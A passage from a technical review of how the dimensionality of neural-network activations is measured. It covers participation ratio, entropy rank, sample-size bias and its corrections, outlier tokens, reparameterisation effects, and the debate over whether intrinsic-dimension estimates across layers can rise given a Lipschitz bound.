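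Suppose the covariance eigenvalues are λ_k = k^(−a) for k from 1 to D, and that widening the layer adds new eigenvalues without changing the existing ones. The total variance is the sum of k^(−a), which grows roughly as D^(1−a)/(1 − a) when a is below 1. The sum of the squared eigenvalues, k^(−2a), approaches a fixed value when a is above 1/2. The participation ratio is the first sum squared divided by the second, so it grows like D^(2(1−a)) for a between 1/2 and 1.

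If S is the total variance, the k-th direction's share is k^(−a)/S, and the negative logarithm of that share is ln S + a ln k. The entropy is the variance-weighted average of this quantity, which is ln S plus a times the weighted average of ln k. When a is below 1, ln S is (1 − a) ln D plus a constant. Most of the variance lies at values of k comparable to D, so the weighted average of ln k is ln D minus a constant. The entropy is therefore ln D plus a constant, and the entropy rank, which is the exponential of the entropy, grows in proportion to D.

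When a = 1, the total variance is about ln D and the average of ln k is about half of ln D, so the entropy rank grows roughly like √D · ln D and the participation ratio like (ln D)². When a > 1, the entropy and both sums in the participation ratio converge, so both measures level off as D grows.

The PCA threshold, the number of directions holding 90% of the variance, is a fixed fraction of D when a is below 1. It grows roughly like D^0.9 when a = 1 and levels off when a is above 1.

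The table below gives exact values for layers of 512 and 4,096 neurons. The number in brackets is the growth exponent inferred from those two widths, where 1 means growth in proportion to width and 0 means no growth.

| Decay exponent a | Directions for 90% of variance | Entropy rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 378 → 2,957 (0.99) | 293 → 1,959 (0.91) | 123 → 470 (0.64) |
| 1.0 | 259 → 1,683 (0.90) | 117 → 431 (0.63) | 28 → 48 (0.26) |
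| 1.2 | 144 → 557 (0.65) | 53 → 112 (0.36) | 12.5 → 15.6 (0.11) |
| 1.5 | 34 → 48 (0.17) | 17 → 21 (0.10) | 5.3 → 5.5 (0.02) |

Correct calculations on the same networks could show that the dimension grows almost as fast as the width or that it has nearly stopped growing, depending on the measure used. Jha and Reagen found different growth exponents for the entropy rank and the participation ratio in feed-forward layers. Such a difference does not by itself show that widening changed the shape of the spectrum.

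A measure can also level off only at widths too large to observe. At a = 1.2, the participation ratio approaches 23, the 90% count approaches about 57,000, and the entropy rank approaches about 1,180, more than ten times its value at 4,096 neurons. A power law fitted to realistic widths would not show these ceilings. Roy and Vetterli's version of the effective rank would have no ceiling here, because it uses singular values, which fall with half the exponent, 0.6, so it grows in proportion to D.

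One way to avoid the problem is to report the decay exponent a itself, since, as Li, Agrawal and colleagues point out, it does not change with width. This works only if a single power law fits most of the spectrum.

The participation ratio ignores directions with little variance, so a low value doesn't mean that the network can do without them. Li, Agrawal and colleagues tested this on the language model OLMo-2-7B with multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 97.0% correctly, and 96.6% after they removed the ten directions with the most variance from its representations. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Keeping the top 50 gave 30.8%.

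### How too few inputs create a plateau

All of these measures depend on how many inputs the researcher uses. This dependence is clearest for isotropic data, which have the same variance in every direction. If D neurons vary independently with variance 1, the true covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the participation ratio should be D.

With only P inputs, the entries that should be zero come out slightly positive or negative by chance, typically by about 1/√P. Each of them adds about 1/P to the sum of squares. There are nearly D² of them, so together they add about D²/P to the D contributed by the diagonal. The total variance stays near D. The measured participation ratio is therefore about

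D² / (D + D²/P) = PD / (P + D).

With 1,000 inputs, the measured value is 339 for a layer of 512 neurons and 804 for a layer of 4,096. It grows by a factor of 2.4, while the true value grows eightfold.

| Inputs | Measured at D = 512 | Measured at D = 4,096 | Apparent growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 339 | 804 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 487 | 2,906 | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | 509 | 3,935 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | 512 | 4,096 | 1 |

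With 1,000 inputs, the measured value can't exceed 1,000, however wide the layer becomes. On a graph, this limit would look as if the network had stopped using its extra neurons.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, give a more general rule for when the activation vectors have similar lengths:

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true.

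Q is the number of neurons recorded from a larger population, so the 1/Q term matters for brain recordings but drops out when a researcher measures a whole layer and asks only about that layer. By this rule, the bias depends on the true participation ratio rather than on the width. If the true value is 50, 1,000 inputs give an estimate of about 48, which is good enough for most purposes. The bias is largest for isotropic data, and most trained layers are far from isotropic.

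The entropy rank and the PCA threshold are more sensitive to the number of inputs because they depend more on the smallest eigenvalues. After centring, 1,000 inputs span at most 999 directions, so in a layer of 4,096 neurons at least 3,097 of the measured eigenvalues must be zero, whatever the true variances are.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) counts the directions needed to capture 95% of the total variance of gradients, which raise the same sampling problem as activations. For three language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 200 samples gave counts of 96, 100 and 107. The leading directions differed between the two halves of the sample, so the paper describes the counts as properties of the sample rather than stable properties of the models.

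Dividing by the maximum possible value doesn't correct the bias. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) divides both the participation ratio and the entropy rank by the number of inputs or the width, whichever is smaller. For isotropic data and 1,000 inputs, this would give a participation ratio of 0.66 at 512 neurons and 0.80 at 4,096, so the wider layer would appear to use more of its space. Dividing by the width would give 0.66 and 0.20, making the wider layer appear to use much less. The true fraction of the space in use is 1 in both layers.

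### Correcting the bias

The participation ratio has another form that shows where the bias comes from. For centred vectors, it equals

(average squared length)² / (average squared dot product of two different inputs).

The dot product of two vectors is zero when they are perpendicular and large when they point the same way. If the cloud spreads over many directions, two vectors drawn at random from it are nearly perpendicular, so the denominator is small and the ratio is large.

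The standard calculation also includes each vector's dot product with itself. These products are large whatever the shape of the cloud, because every vector points in the same direction as itself. One in P of all the pairs is a vector paired with itself, and in the isotropic example these pairs add the extra D²/P to the denominator.

In 2025, Chun and colleagues introduced estimators that leave out such overlaps in both the numerator and the denominator. The row-corrected version averages only over different inputs, the column-corrected version averages only over different neurons, and a third version does both. Every input contributes to the average activation, so subtracting that average creates further overlaps. The complete formula therefore uses groups of up to four different inputs. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is slightly biased.

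They first tested the estimators on noisy synthetic data with a true dimension of 50. With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, their rule predicts that the standard formula would give only about 29, even without the noise. The version with both corrections recovered 50 across a wide range of sample sizes, with a slight error when there were very few inputs or neurons.

They also took vectors from Llama 3, a language model, for 483 sentences in each of nine languages. In the last layer, which has 4,096 coordinates, the standard estimate fell when they used fewer sentences, while the row-corrected estimate stayed nearly constant. Correcting for the sampling of neurons made no difference, as expected when every neuron is available. The true dimension is unknown, so these results show that the row-corrected estimate barely depends on the number of sentences, but not that it is accurate.

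When Chun and colleagues used a tenth of the sentences, the standard formula gave values that were much too low but still showed which layers had higher dimensions than others. This supports using the formula to compare layers within one model, but comparisons across widths are less reliable. The bias grows with the true value, so it may make the dimension appear to change less with width than it does.

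These corrections apply only to the participation ratio. For the entropy rank or a PCA threshold, the practical way to check the sample size is to repeat the measurement on random subsets, as with TwoNN. If the result is noticeably lower on the subsets, the full sample is probably too small.

Noise has the opposite effect and raises the participation ratio. Adding independent noise of variance 0.01 to every neuron in a layer of 1,000 with the earlier spectrum of 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 raises the ratio from 3.0 to 7.8. In a layer of 4,000 neurons with the same five real directions and the same noise per neuron, it rises to 36. The variance in each noisy direction is negligible, but the combined variance grows with width, so the wider network appears to use more dimensions.

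*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) corrects for this kind of noise in language models. It represents each token by its average vector over a number of contexts, so every average carries some random error. The error is larger for better models because their vectors change more with context, so it can distort the comparison the measure is meant to support. The paper therefore splits the contexts into two halves, averages each half separately, and computes the covariance between the two sets of averages. Real differences between tokens appear in both halves, but the random errors are independent between halves and cancel on average.

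### Large coordinates and outlying tokens

In many transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take much larger values than the rest. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calls them "rogue dimensions" and shows that a handful of them dominate the usual measure of similarity between tokens. They can also dominate the covariance matrix. In the models Chakraborty and colleagues examined, the largest coordinate accounted for about 9% of the variance on average, and the top five accounted for about 19%.

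A large but constant coordinate has no variance, so centring removes it. Without centring, the average vector behaves like an extra direction with an eigenvalue equal to the vector's squared length. If that squared length is 144 and the vector is perpendicular to the five directions in the example above, the participation ratio falls from 3.0 to 1.2.

Subtracting the overall average does not remove differences between groups of inputs. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) splits the covariance of pooled data into two parts, the average covariance within groups and the covariance of the group averages. If one group's average is far from the others, the second part can be much larger than the first. In language models, a single token can be enough to cause this.

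Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that, in the middle layers of several models, the vector for the marker that begins a text becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than those of other tokens. If one token in a passage of 1,000 has a vector of length 100 and the others have length 1, its squared length is 10,000 and the others' squared lengths add up to 999. One direction therefore holds at least 91% of the total, and the participation ratio is at most 1.21. Centring hardly changes this, because one token in 1,000 barely moves the average.

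An experiment on LLaMA3 8B tested the cause by removing the first feed-forward layer's contribution to that one token. The token's vector then stayed about as long as the others, and the entropy of the spectrum, computed separately for each prompt, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Most of the apparent compression in those layers therefore came from one token, and excluding it may give a very different dimension.

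The effect also makes models hard to compare. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds that models with very large activations in their middle layers need only one or two components to explain 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers, while other models need hundreds.

### Changes of basis that leave the network unchanged

*All Bark and No Bite* proposes correcting for large coordinates by standardising them, which means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The result depends on which axes describe the data. Take two independent directions with variances 100 and 1. If each direction lies along one coordinate axis, standardising gives both a variance of 1 and raises the participation ratio from 1.02 to 2. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, both coordinates already have the same variance, so standardising leaves the participation ratio at 1.02.

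The axes of a transformer's residual stream are partly arbitrary. Rotating the stream and building the opposite rotation into the neighbouring weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) used such rotations to test column-permutation parallel analysis, a popular way of choosing the number of components.

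Parallel analysis compares the spectrum of the real data with that of shuffled data. It shuffles each coordinate's values separately across tokens, which destroys the correlations between coordinates but preserves their variances. It then keeps the leading components whose eigenvalues exceed nearly all of the corresponding eigenvalues from repeated shuffles. Rotating the data leaves the real eigenvalues unchanged but changes the variances of individual coordinates, and therefore the shuffled eigenvalues used for comparison.

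Karasan applied five rotations to each of five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, and tested them on passages from three question-answering datasets. In checks, the rotated models produced the same words as the originals. In the cleanest test, which centred the data without standardising them, the number of selected components changed in 1,141 of 1,200 cases, even though the real spectrum had not changed.

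The full procedure also standardised the coordinates, and with that step the count changed for 79% of passages in a typical comparison. The changes were usually small, with a median of 2 components out of about 39. But the procedure used those components to judge whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question, and that judgement changed for 26% of passages in the median comparison. Reshuffling with a new random seed, without any rotation, changed none of 1,200 judgements.

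The participation ratio, the entropy rank and the PCA threshold depend only on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, so rotating the activations does not change them unless the researcher standardises the activations first. Karasan's alternative scores, one of which uses a 90% variance threshold, stayed the same under rotation up to rounding error, and they distinguished the two kinds of passage about equally well.

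Rescaling individual neurons can change these measures. In a layer with ReLU activations, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its variance 100 times as large without changing the function the network computes. If the layer has 100 independent neurons of equal variance, rescaling one of them this way lowers the participation ratio from 100 to 3.9 and the entropy rank from 100 to about 20, while the 90% count falls only from 90 to 81.

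Whether to standardise the coordinates depends on the layer. In a ReLU feed-forward layer, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so a general rotation would change the function but rescaling the neurons would not. Standardising removes this arbitrary choice of scale, but it also gives nearly inactive neurons as much weight as active ones. In the residual stream, rotations don't change the function, so standardising makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. It is safer there to leave the coordinates unscaled and report the measures with and without the outlying tokens.

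## Do the estimates track the true dimension?

Neighbour-based estimates of dimension nearly always rise through the early layers of a trained network and fall through the later ones. But in most networks, a short proof shows that the true dimension of a whole layer's activations cannot be higher than that of the layer before, so the estimates must depend at least partly on something other than the true dimension. Many researchers nonetheless take the rise as a sign that the network is building a richer description of its inputs.

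### The rise and fall across layers

Ansuini and colleagues established the pattern in 14 image classifiers. They took 500 photographs from each of the seven largest categories of ImageNet, ran TwoNN on each category separately, and averaged the results. In the VGG and ResNet families, the estimate peaked at 100 to 120, about 20% to 40% of the way through the network, then fell to around 10 at the output. They called this a "hunchback" shape. An untrained VGG-16 had a nearly flat profile. In the trained VGG-16, the estimate kept rising after the number of neurons per layer had begun to fall, so layer size doesn't explain the shape.

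The height of the peak is much less certain than its position. Values above 100 are far outside the range where TwoNN has proved accurate on data of known dimension, and 500 points are very few for estimating such a high dimension. The value at the output is also hard to interpret. Ansuini and colleagues argue that a network needs about 10 dimensions to tell 1,000 categories apart, because 2^10 is just over 1,000. That holds only if each coordinate takes two values. A single continuous coordinate can separate any number of categories, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku represents 150 character counts along one curve.

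Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, found the same rise and fall in two smaller classifiers, one trained on pictures of clothing and one on small colour photographs. They used two quite different estimators, the first based on distances between nearest neighbours. For the second, they linked each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, measured distances along these links, and looked for the sphere whose distances had the most similar distribution. Both estimators gave the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of TwoNN.

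In one of their untrained networks, a ResNet, the neighbour-based estimate rose almost continuously from layer to layer, whereas it stayed flat in the untrained VGG-16. Random weights can therefore produce a rise too. The later fall depends more clearly on training, which lowered the neighbour-based estimates in the last layers in both studies.

Transformers show similar profiles. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) reports a hump in transformers that generate images, peaking at about 25 in the smallest model and 32 in the largest. In transformers trained on protein sequences, the estimate plateaus in the middle layers.

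### A phase of abstraction?

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues studied five language models in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024). Each model had 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates. From each of three text collections they drew 50,000 passages of 20 words and punctuation marks, split them into batches of 10,000, and used Gride to estimate the dimension of the last token's vectors. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, the main peak in estimated dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second, usually smaller peak near the end.

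They interpret the main peak as a phase of abstraction, in which the model turns a string of words into a representation of grammar and meaning. Two controls suggest that the peak depends on what the model has learned about language. When they shuffled the words in each collection, the estimates stayed low in every layer. In Pythia, whose developers published snapshots from different stages of training, the peak appeared only as training progressed.

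Cheng and colleagues chose Gride's neighbourhood size separately for ordinary and shuffled text, which could have distorted the first comparison. But for one collection, made up of novels, the two sizes happened to match in both OPT and Pythia, and the peak for ordinary text was still clearly higher.

They also trained small classifiers to recover facts about the sentence from each layer's vectors. Sentence length became much harder to recover at the start of the peak or just before it. Classifiers for detecting swapped words, or a word that didn't fit, reached their best or near-best accuracy within the peak. In OPT, where the peak comes late, these changes also came late. This is the most persuasive evidence, because OPT has the same depth and width as the other models.

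In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the peak in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, three of them new to this kind of study. They then removed one layer at a time and counted how often the model still predicted the same next word, using sentences that nest one clause inside another ("The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting…") and matched sentences that join the clauses with "and". In four of the six models, removing a layer within the peak changed noticeably more predictions. This links the peak to the model's behaviour, although for two other grammatical contrasts only the first and last layers stood out.

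*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* offers a different interpretation, placing the formation of meaning in the valley after the first peak, where the estimate is low. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come partly from differences in method, since the earlier work averaged the vectors of all tokens and they used only the last token's vector.

All of this evidence links certain layers to a change in what the network does, and it would hold even if the estimates did not measure dimension.

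### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) had already noticed that a rising profile should be impossible. They attributed the rise to estimator error and still used the estimate as a measure of complexity. Schulte and Rügamer proved the impossibility as a theorem and drew a much harsher conclusion.

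The theorem concerns Lipschitz maps. A function f is Lipschitz if it never stretches the distance between any two points by more than a fixed factor L, which can be very large but must be finite.

Take an activation vector x in one layer, and let y = f(x) be the corresponding vector in the next. Draw a ball of radius ρ around x. Every point in that ball lands within a distance Lρ of y, so the ball of radius Lρ around y holds at least as much probability. If μ is the distribution of activations in the first layer and ν the distribution in the second, then

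ν(B(y, Lρ)) ≥ μ(B(x, ρ)).

Now take logarithms and divide both sides by log(Lρ). This is negative once ρ is small enough, so the inequality flips:

log ν(B(y, Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log ρ + log L).

As ρ shrinks to 0, log ρ goes to minus infinity, so the constant log L becomes negligible. The left side approaches the pointwise dimension at y and the right side approaches the pointwise dimension at x. The dimension at y is therefore no higher than the dimension at x.

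Applying this to each layer in turn shows that the dimension can only stay the same or fall. Schulte and Rügamer prove the same for the Hausdorff dimension, another standard definition, which is based on covering a set with small pieces.

If a layer were only a continuous function of the one before, its dimension could be higher. A space-filling curve, for example, continuously maps a line segment onto an entire square, raising the dimension from 1 to 2. It does this by stretching some tiny distances by arbitrarily large factors, which the Lipschitz condition rules out.

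The ReLU is the simplest case where the estimates conflict with the theorem. Replacing negative values with zero never moves two points farther apart, so L is 1 and the true dimension cannot rise. Yet Recanatesi and colleagues found that ReLU steps multiplied the estimated dimension by an average of 1.16 (± 0.19).

A mixture of several manifolds would not resolve the conflict, because the proof applies at each point separately. Schulte and Rügamer also checked this on ResNet-34 and found that the estimates rose within individual image categories.

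They conclude that estimated profiles are "not at all indicative" of the true dimensions, even for relative comparisons. The estimate can rise in a network where the true dimension cannot, so a higher estimate does not always mean a higher dimension. This undermines the argument researchers often make that estimates above 20 are lower bounds whose rises and falls are still informative.

However, the theorem does not show which of the two estimates is wrong. If the peak value of 100 to 120 is too low, as Ansuini and colleagues suppose, then the photographs themselves must have at least that many dimensions, and the largest error would be in the low estimate for the input.

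### Does the theorem apply to real networks?

Most components of a network are Lipschitz. Schulte and Rügamer list linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling, and the step that adds a layer's output to its input. Normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its own size, which would not be Lipschitz near zero, but implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the divisor. A chain of Lipschitz maps is also Lipschitz, with a factor no larger than the product of the individual factors.

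Self-attention, the step in which a transformer moves information between tokens, is an exception. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the standard version has no finite L over all possible inputs. If one token's vector is zero, it attends equally to all the tokens. A tiny change to that vector shifts attention towards some of them, and the resulting change in the output grows with the variance of the other tokens' vectors, which can be arbitrarily large.

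This exception barely weakens the theorem. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the subject, self-attention is still Lipschitz within any bounded region, with a factor that depends on the length of the text and the size of the inputs. That is enough for the proof, because pointwise dimension depends only on tiny balls around each point. The five models that Cheng and colleagues studied also normalise their vectors before each attention step, which keeps the inputs bounded. The feed-forward layers in Llama and Mistral multiply two functions of the input together, so they have no finite L over unlimited inputs either, but they do have one over bounded inputs, so the theorem still applies.

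Some networks involve discrete choices, such as sending each token to the few feed-forward blocks with the highest scores. The output can jump when the choice changes, so no finite L exists. But there are finitely many possible choices, and for each one the network is Lipschitz on the inputs that lead to it. The set of outputs is therefore a finite union of sets, none with a higher dimension than the set of inputs. A finite union has the dimension of its highest-dimensional part, so the dimension still cannot rise.

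Language models raise a more serious problem. The theorem compares all the activations in one layer with all those in the next, but researchers usually measure only the last token's vector, and attention keeps adding information from other tokens to that vector. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, and each token's vector varies along one coordinate, independently of the other. The last token's vectors form a one-dimensional set. If attention then adds the first token's vector to the last one's, the set can become two-dimensional. This is consistent with the theorem because both coordinates were already present in the previous layer.

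The same gap affects vision transformers when researchers measure only the extra token that summarises the image, as Schulte and Rügamer did. In the standard design, this token's vector starts out identical for every image, so its dimension starts at 0 and must rise for the token to be useful. The theorem therefore contradicts the rising profiles of convolutional classifiers, which are measured on whole layers, but a rise in the last token's vectors could be real.

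### The exact dimension of text

Schulte and Rügamer's other result for language models is that the possible vectors in every layer strictly have dimension 0, and this does cover the last token. One could list every possible prompt in order of length, and a deterministic model produces one vector per layer for each position in each prompt, so the possible vectors are countable. Any vector that occurs has positive probability, so its pointwise dimension is 0 for the same reason as in a finite set.

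Stored images are also finite in number, since each pixel takes one of a limited set of values. Schulte and Rügamer reply that light varies continuously and a camera only rounds it off, whereas two words have no natural halfway point between them. This is a reasonable basis for treating images as samples from a smooth shape. It doesn't help describe a language model, where an estimator that returned 0 for every layer would be correct but useless, because any finite set of points has dimension 0.

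The gaps between possible vectors also have little effect on most measurements. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens, and a sample of 10,000 is far too small to show that the possible vectors are separate points. The estimates describe how the sample is arranged at a scale much larger than the gaps.

### What makes the estimates rise?

Schulte and Rügamer looked for what could make the estimates rise if the dimension does not. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using the last token's vectors from 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. They averaged Gride estimates over six neighbourhood scales and left the final layer out of most comparisons because a normalisation step there changes the vectors drastically.

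The distances between neighbours grew from layer to layer. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes the estimate up. Suppose a typical vector has its nearest neighbour at distance 10 and its second nearest at 11. The ratio of 1.10 corresponds to about 7 dimensions. If both distances grow by 10, to 20 and 21, the ratio falls to 1.05 and the estimate rises to about 14. In later layers, the distances to far neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

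Every layer of a transformer has the same width, so width cannot explain why the estimates differ between layers. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) cites this as a reason to trust comparisons between layers, but the neighbour distances can still change for other reasons.

The average cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, cannot explain the pattern either, because it barely changed across layers. It stayed around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia.

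The lengths of the vectors looked more promising, because they grew from layer to layer in all three models and closely followed the neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the model moves the last token's vector into a different region for each prompt as it adds the context needed to predict the next word. But growth in length can't be the whole cause, because doubling every vector leaves all the distance ratios unchanged. The estimates also have the same hump in convolutional classifiers, where the lengths mostly shrink through the network.

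The effect on the ratios depends on how the growth is distributed. If a layer adds an independent component to each vector, all the squared distances increase by about the same amount, for near and far neighbours alike, so the ratios move towards 1, as in the example above. Spreading variation over more directions has this effect, whereas multiplying everything by a constant leaves the ratios unchanged.

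This fits Schulte and Rügamer's finding that the Gride estimates most closely matched the entropy of each layer's eigenvalues, which is the logarithm of the entropy rank. The entropy rose steeply in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much as the estimates did. Schulte and Rügamer found a similar match in convolutional classifiers and vision transformers. A rise in entropy doesn't conflict with the theorem, because a Lipschitz map can bend a curve into new directions or spread variance more evenly over existing ones. They therefore propose reading the estimated profiles as a sign of how variance is distributed across straight directions.

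The TwoNN estimate and the entropy rank can rise together even when the true dimension stays the same. For example, 10,000 points spread evenly through a box measuring 1 × 1 × 0.001 have a true dimension of 3. But neighbours are typically about 0.005 apart, several times the thickness of the box, so TwoNN gives about 2. The entropy rank is also 2, because the third direction has almost no variance. If a layer stretches the thickness by a factor of 1,000, the box becomes a cube and both measures rise to about 3.

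Ansuini and colleagues had run an experiment of this kind on handwritten digits. They drew a random number for each image, multiplied it by 100 and added the result to every pixel, which shifted the brightness of the whole image. This change can only have left the true dimension the same or raised it by one. But the estimate for the input fell from about 13 to about 3, because the images were now spread out mainly along one direction. A network trained on these images still classified about 98% correctly, and its profile had a hump that did not appear with the original digits.

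A single convolutional layer could produce that rise. Except near the edges of the image, a filter whose weights sum to zero gives the same response when a constant is added to every pixel. Such a filter would remove the variation in brightness, raising the estimate while the true dimension stayed the same or fell. Ansuini and colleagues gave essentially this explanation for the rise in large classifiers, where early layers remove the differences in brightness and contrast that dominate the raw photographs. Their explanation is consistent with the theorem if the "dimension" of the input means its dimension at the scale of the sample.

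The link with entropy is looser than the matching curves suggest. Schulte and Rügamer compare the curves by eye and do not test whether changing one quantity changes the other. Ansuini and colleagues modelled artificial points on the activations in the last hidden layer of VGG-16. The two sets had the same entropy by construction, but TwoNN's estimate was far higher for the artificial points. Ansuini and colleagues also found that the number of directions holding 90% of the variance varied across layers in much the same way in a trained and an untrained VGG-16, although TwoNN's estimates varied very differently. The spread of variance may account for much of the rise between layers, but TwoNN's estimates must also depend on curvature, clustering or other structure that the eigenvalues do not capture.

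Schulte and Rügamer suggest, as a minimum test for future estimators, that the estimate should not rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. They note that passing would not prove an estimator reliable, since one that always gave the same number would pass. The thin box shows why the test is difficult. To give the correct answer of 3 before the stretch, an estimator has to count the thickness of the box, which in real data would look the same as noise.

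### Repeated words and two kinds of neighbourhood

The choice of inputs can change the estimates as much as the choice of layer. In the first layer of models such as Llama, two prompts that end in the same word have exactly the same last-token vector. Later layers mix in the context, and the vectors spread out into a cluster around each word. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, tested how these clusters affect estimates of dimension.

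They built eleven sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each passage cut off at a noun in its fourth sentence. In the first set, all the passages ended in the same noun, used in different contexts. The next set had 25 nouns with 400 passages each, and so on up to 10,000 different nouns. They ran Gride on the final noun's vectors in every layer of Qwen3-8B. Gride compares two neighbours of each point, with ranks k/2 and k, and they used six values of k from 16 to 512.

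With N passages and n different nouns, each noun occurs m = N/n times, so each vector shares its noun with m − 1 others. If k is smaller than m, both neighbours can belong to that same noun, and the estimate reflects how the noun's vectors vary with context. Once k reaches m, at least one neighbour must belong to a different noun. Once k/2 reaches m, both must, and the estimate reflects how different nouns are arranged. The switch therefore begins at n = N/k and is complete at n = 2N/k.

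| Rank of the farther neighbour (k) | Switch begins | Switch complete |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 625 nouns | 1,250 nouns |
| 128 | 78 nouns | 156 nouns |
| 512 | 20 nouns | 39 nouns |

The measurements followed this rule closely. When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against k/m, the curves for all six values of k nearly coincided, with no adjustable parameters. The switch also came at the predicted point in seven other models, when the Levina-Bickel estimator replaced Gride, and when the words were a mixture of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

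The rule assumes that a word's vectors cluster. They did in the early and middle layers, where nearly all the neighbours inside the predicted range belonged to the same word. In the last layers, the fraction of same-word neighbours fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied sets, which is still far above chance.

Sets with fewer nouns had higher estimates below the switch but lower estimates above it, where the effect of adding nouns eventually levelled off. At k = 512, for example, 2,500 and 5,000 nouns gave almost the same estimate.

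Osman and colleagues conjecture that a large cluster shows more of the ways context can change a word's vector. Sampling error could produce the same ordering. When a cluster has only slightly more than k points, each neighbourhood includes most of its points, and estimates are known to fall as neighbourhoods approach the edge of the data.

This reversal can overturn a linguistic conclusion. In an ordinary sample of 10,000 nouns and 10,000 prepositions, the nouns had a higher estimated dimension in nearly every layer. But the nouns included more than 2,600 different words, and the prepositions only about 43. When Osman and colleagues used 25 different nouns and 25 different prepositions, each 400 times, the prepositions had the higher estimate. The greater variety of meanings among nouns may therefore not explain the first result.

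Both comparisons used k = 128. The 43 prepositions average about 230 occurrences each, so many neighbourhoods could contain occurrences of only one word. The 2,600 nouns average about four each, so nearly all of a noun's neighbours must be other nouns. The first comparison therefore measured how different nouns are arranged against how individual prepositions vary by context. The second compared how words vary by context in both groups. It supports the claim that, at that scale, a preposition's vector varies in more ways with its context than a noun's does, but not that prepositions as a class have more dimensions.

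The profiles across layers are more robust. The peak in the middle layers appeared both within and between words, so the peak that Cheng and colleagues found is probably not an artefact of repeated words. But near the switch, a second, sharper peak appeared in the late layers. Osman and colleagues attribute it to the clusters loosening, so that the neighbourhoods include other words.

That should make researchers cautious about late peaks in ordinary text, where common words repeat often. If 10,000 passages end at arbitrary words, several hundred will end in "the" and many others in a word that occurs only once. An estimate for the whole sample is likely to blend the two kinds of geometry, in proportions that can change from layer to layer.

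### Dimension at a stated scale

Defenders of the estimates can accept the theorem and keep most of their findings, because the theorem concerns the limit of ever-smaller balls, which no sample can reach. An estimate can instead describe how the points are arranged at a particular scale, for a particular set of inputs. Recanatesi and colleagues give the example of a sheet of paper, which can correctly be called three-dimensional at the scale of its molecules and two-dimensional at the scale of someone writing on it.

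Many of the researchers Schulte and Rügamer criticise had already said that dimension depends on scale. Cheng and colleagues chose a neighbourhood size within a plateau for each model and text collection, and halving or doubling that size hardly changed the profiles. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) also finds that such changes barely move the peak.

On this reading, the rise in the early layers is real in the same sense that the thin box becomes a cube. Variation that was too small to affect the neighbours in one layer is large enough to affect them in the next. The contrast between ordinary and shuffled text, the growth of the peak during training and the effects of removing layers are still valid evidence about the network. A difference between two networks is also valid evidence if the inputs and the scale are the same and the difference is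 larger than the variation between training runs.

We can't claim that the estimate counts the coordinates needed to describe the activations. If a layer has an estimated dimension of 50 at some scale, it may also have hundreds of weaker directions that the estimate leaves out, and later layers may depend on them. Recanatesi and colleagues conjecture that a peak of 50 would help engineers choose how wide to make a layer. If the estimate depends on scale, that inference needs a separate test of whether the network can do without the weaker directions.

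A rise or fall in the estimate also doesn't show that a layer has added or discarded information. For example, one layer can shrink a direction until it has no effect on the nearest neighbours, and a later layer can stretch it again. The estimate would fall and then recover, even though every input remained distinguishable throughout.

A statement such as "this layer has 40 dimensions" is also incomplete without a description of the inputs. Baroni and colleagues got their highest estimates from 100-word passages, the next highest from 18-word sentences, and lower ones still from shorter sentences. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) varied the number of worked examples in a prompt. The profiles were similar in the early layers but diverged from the middle of the network onwards, so even the shape of the profile partly depends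 on the prompt.

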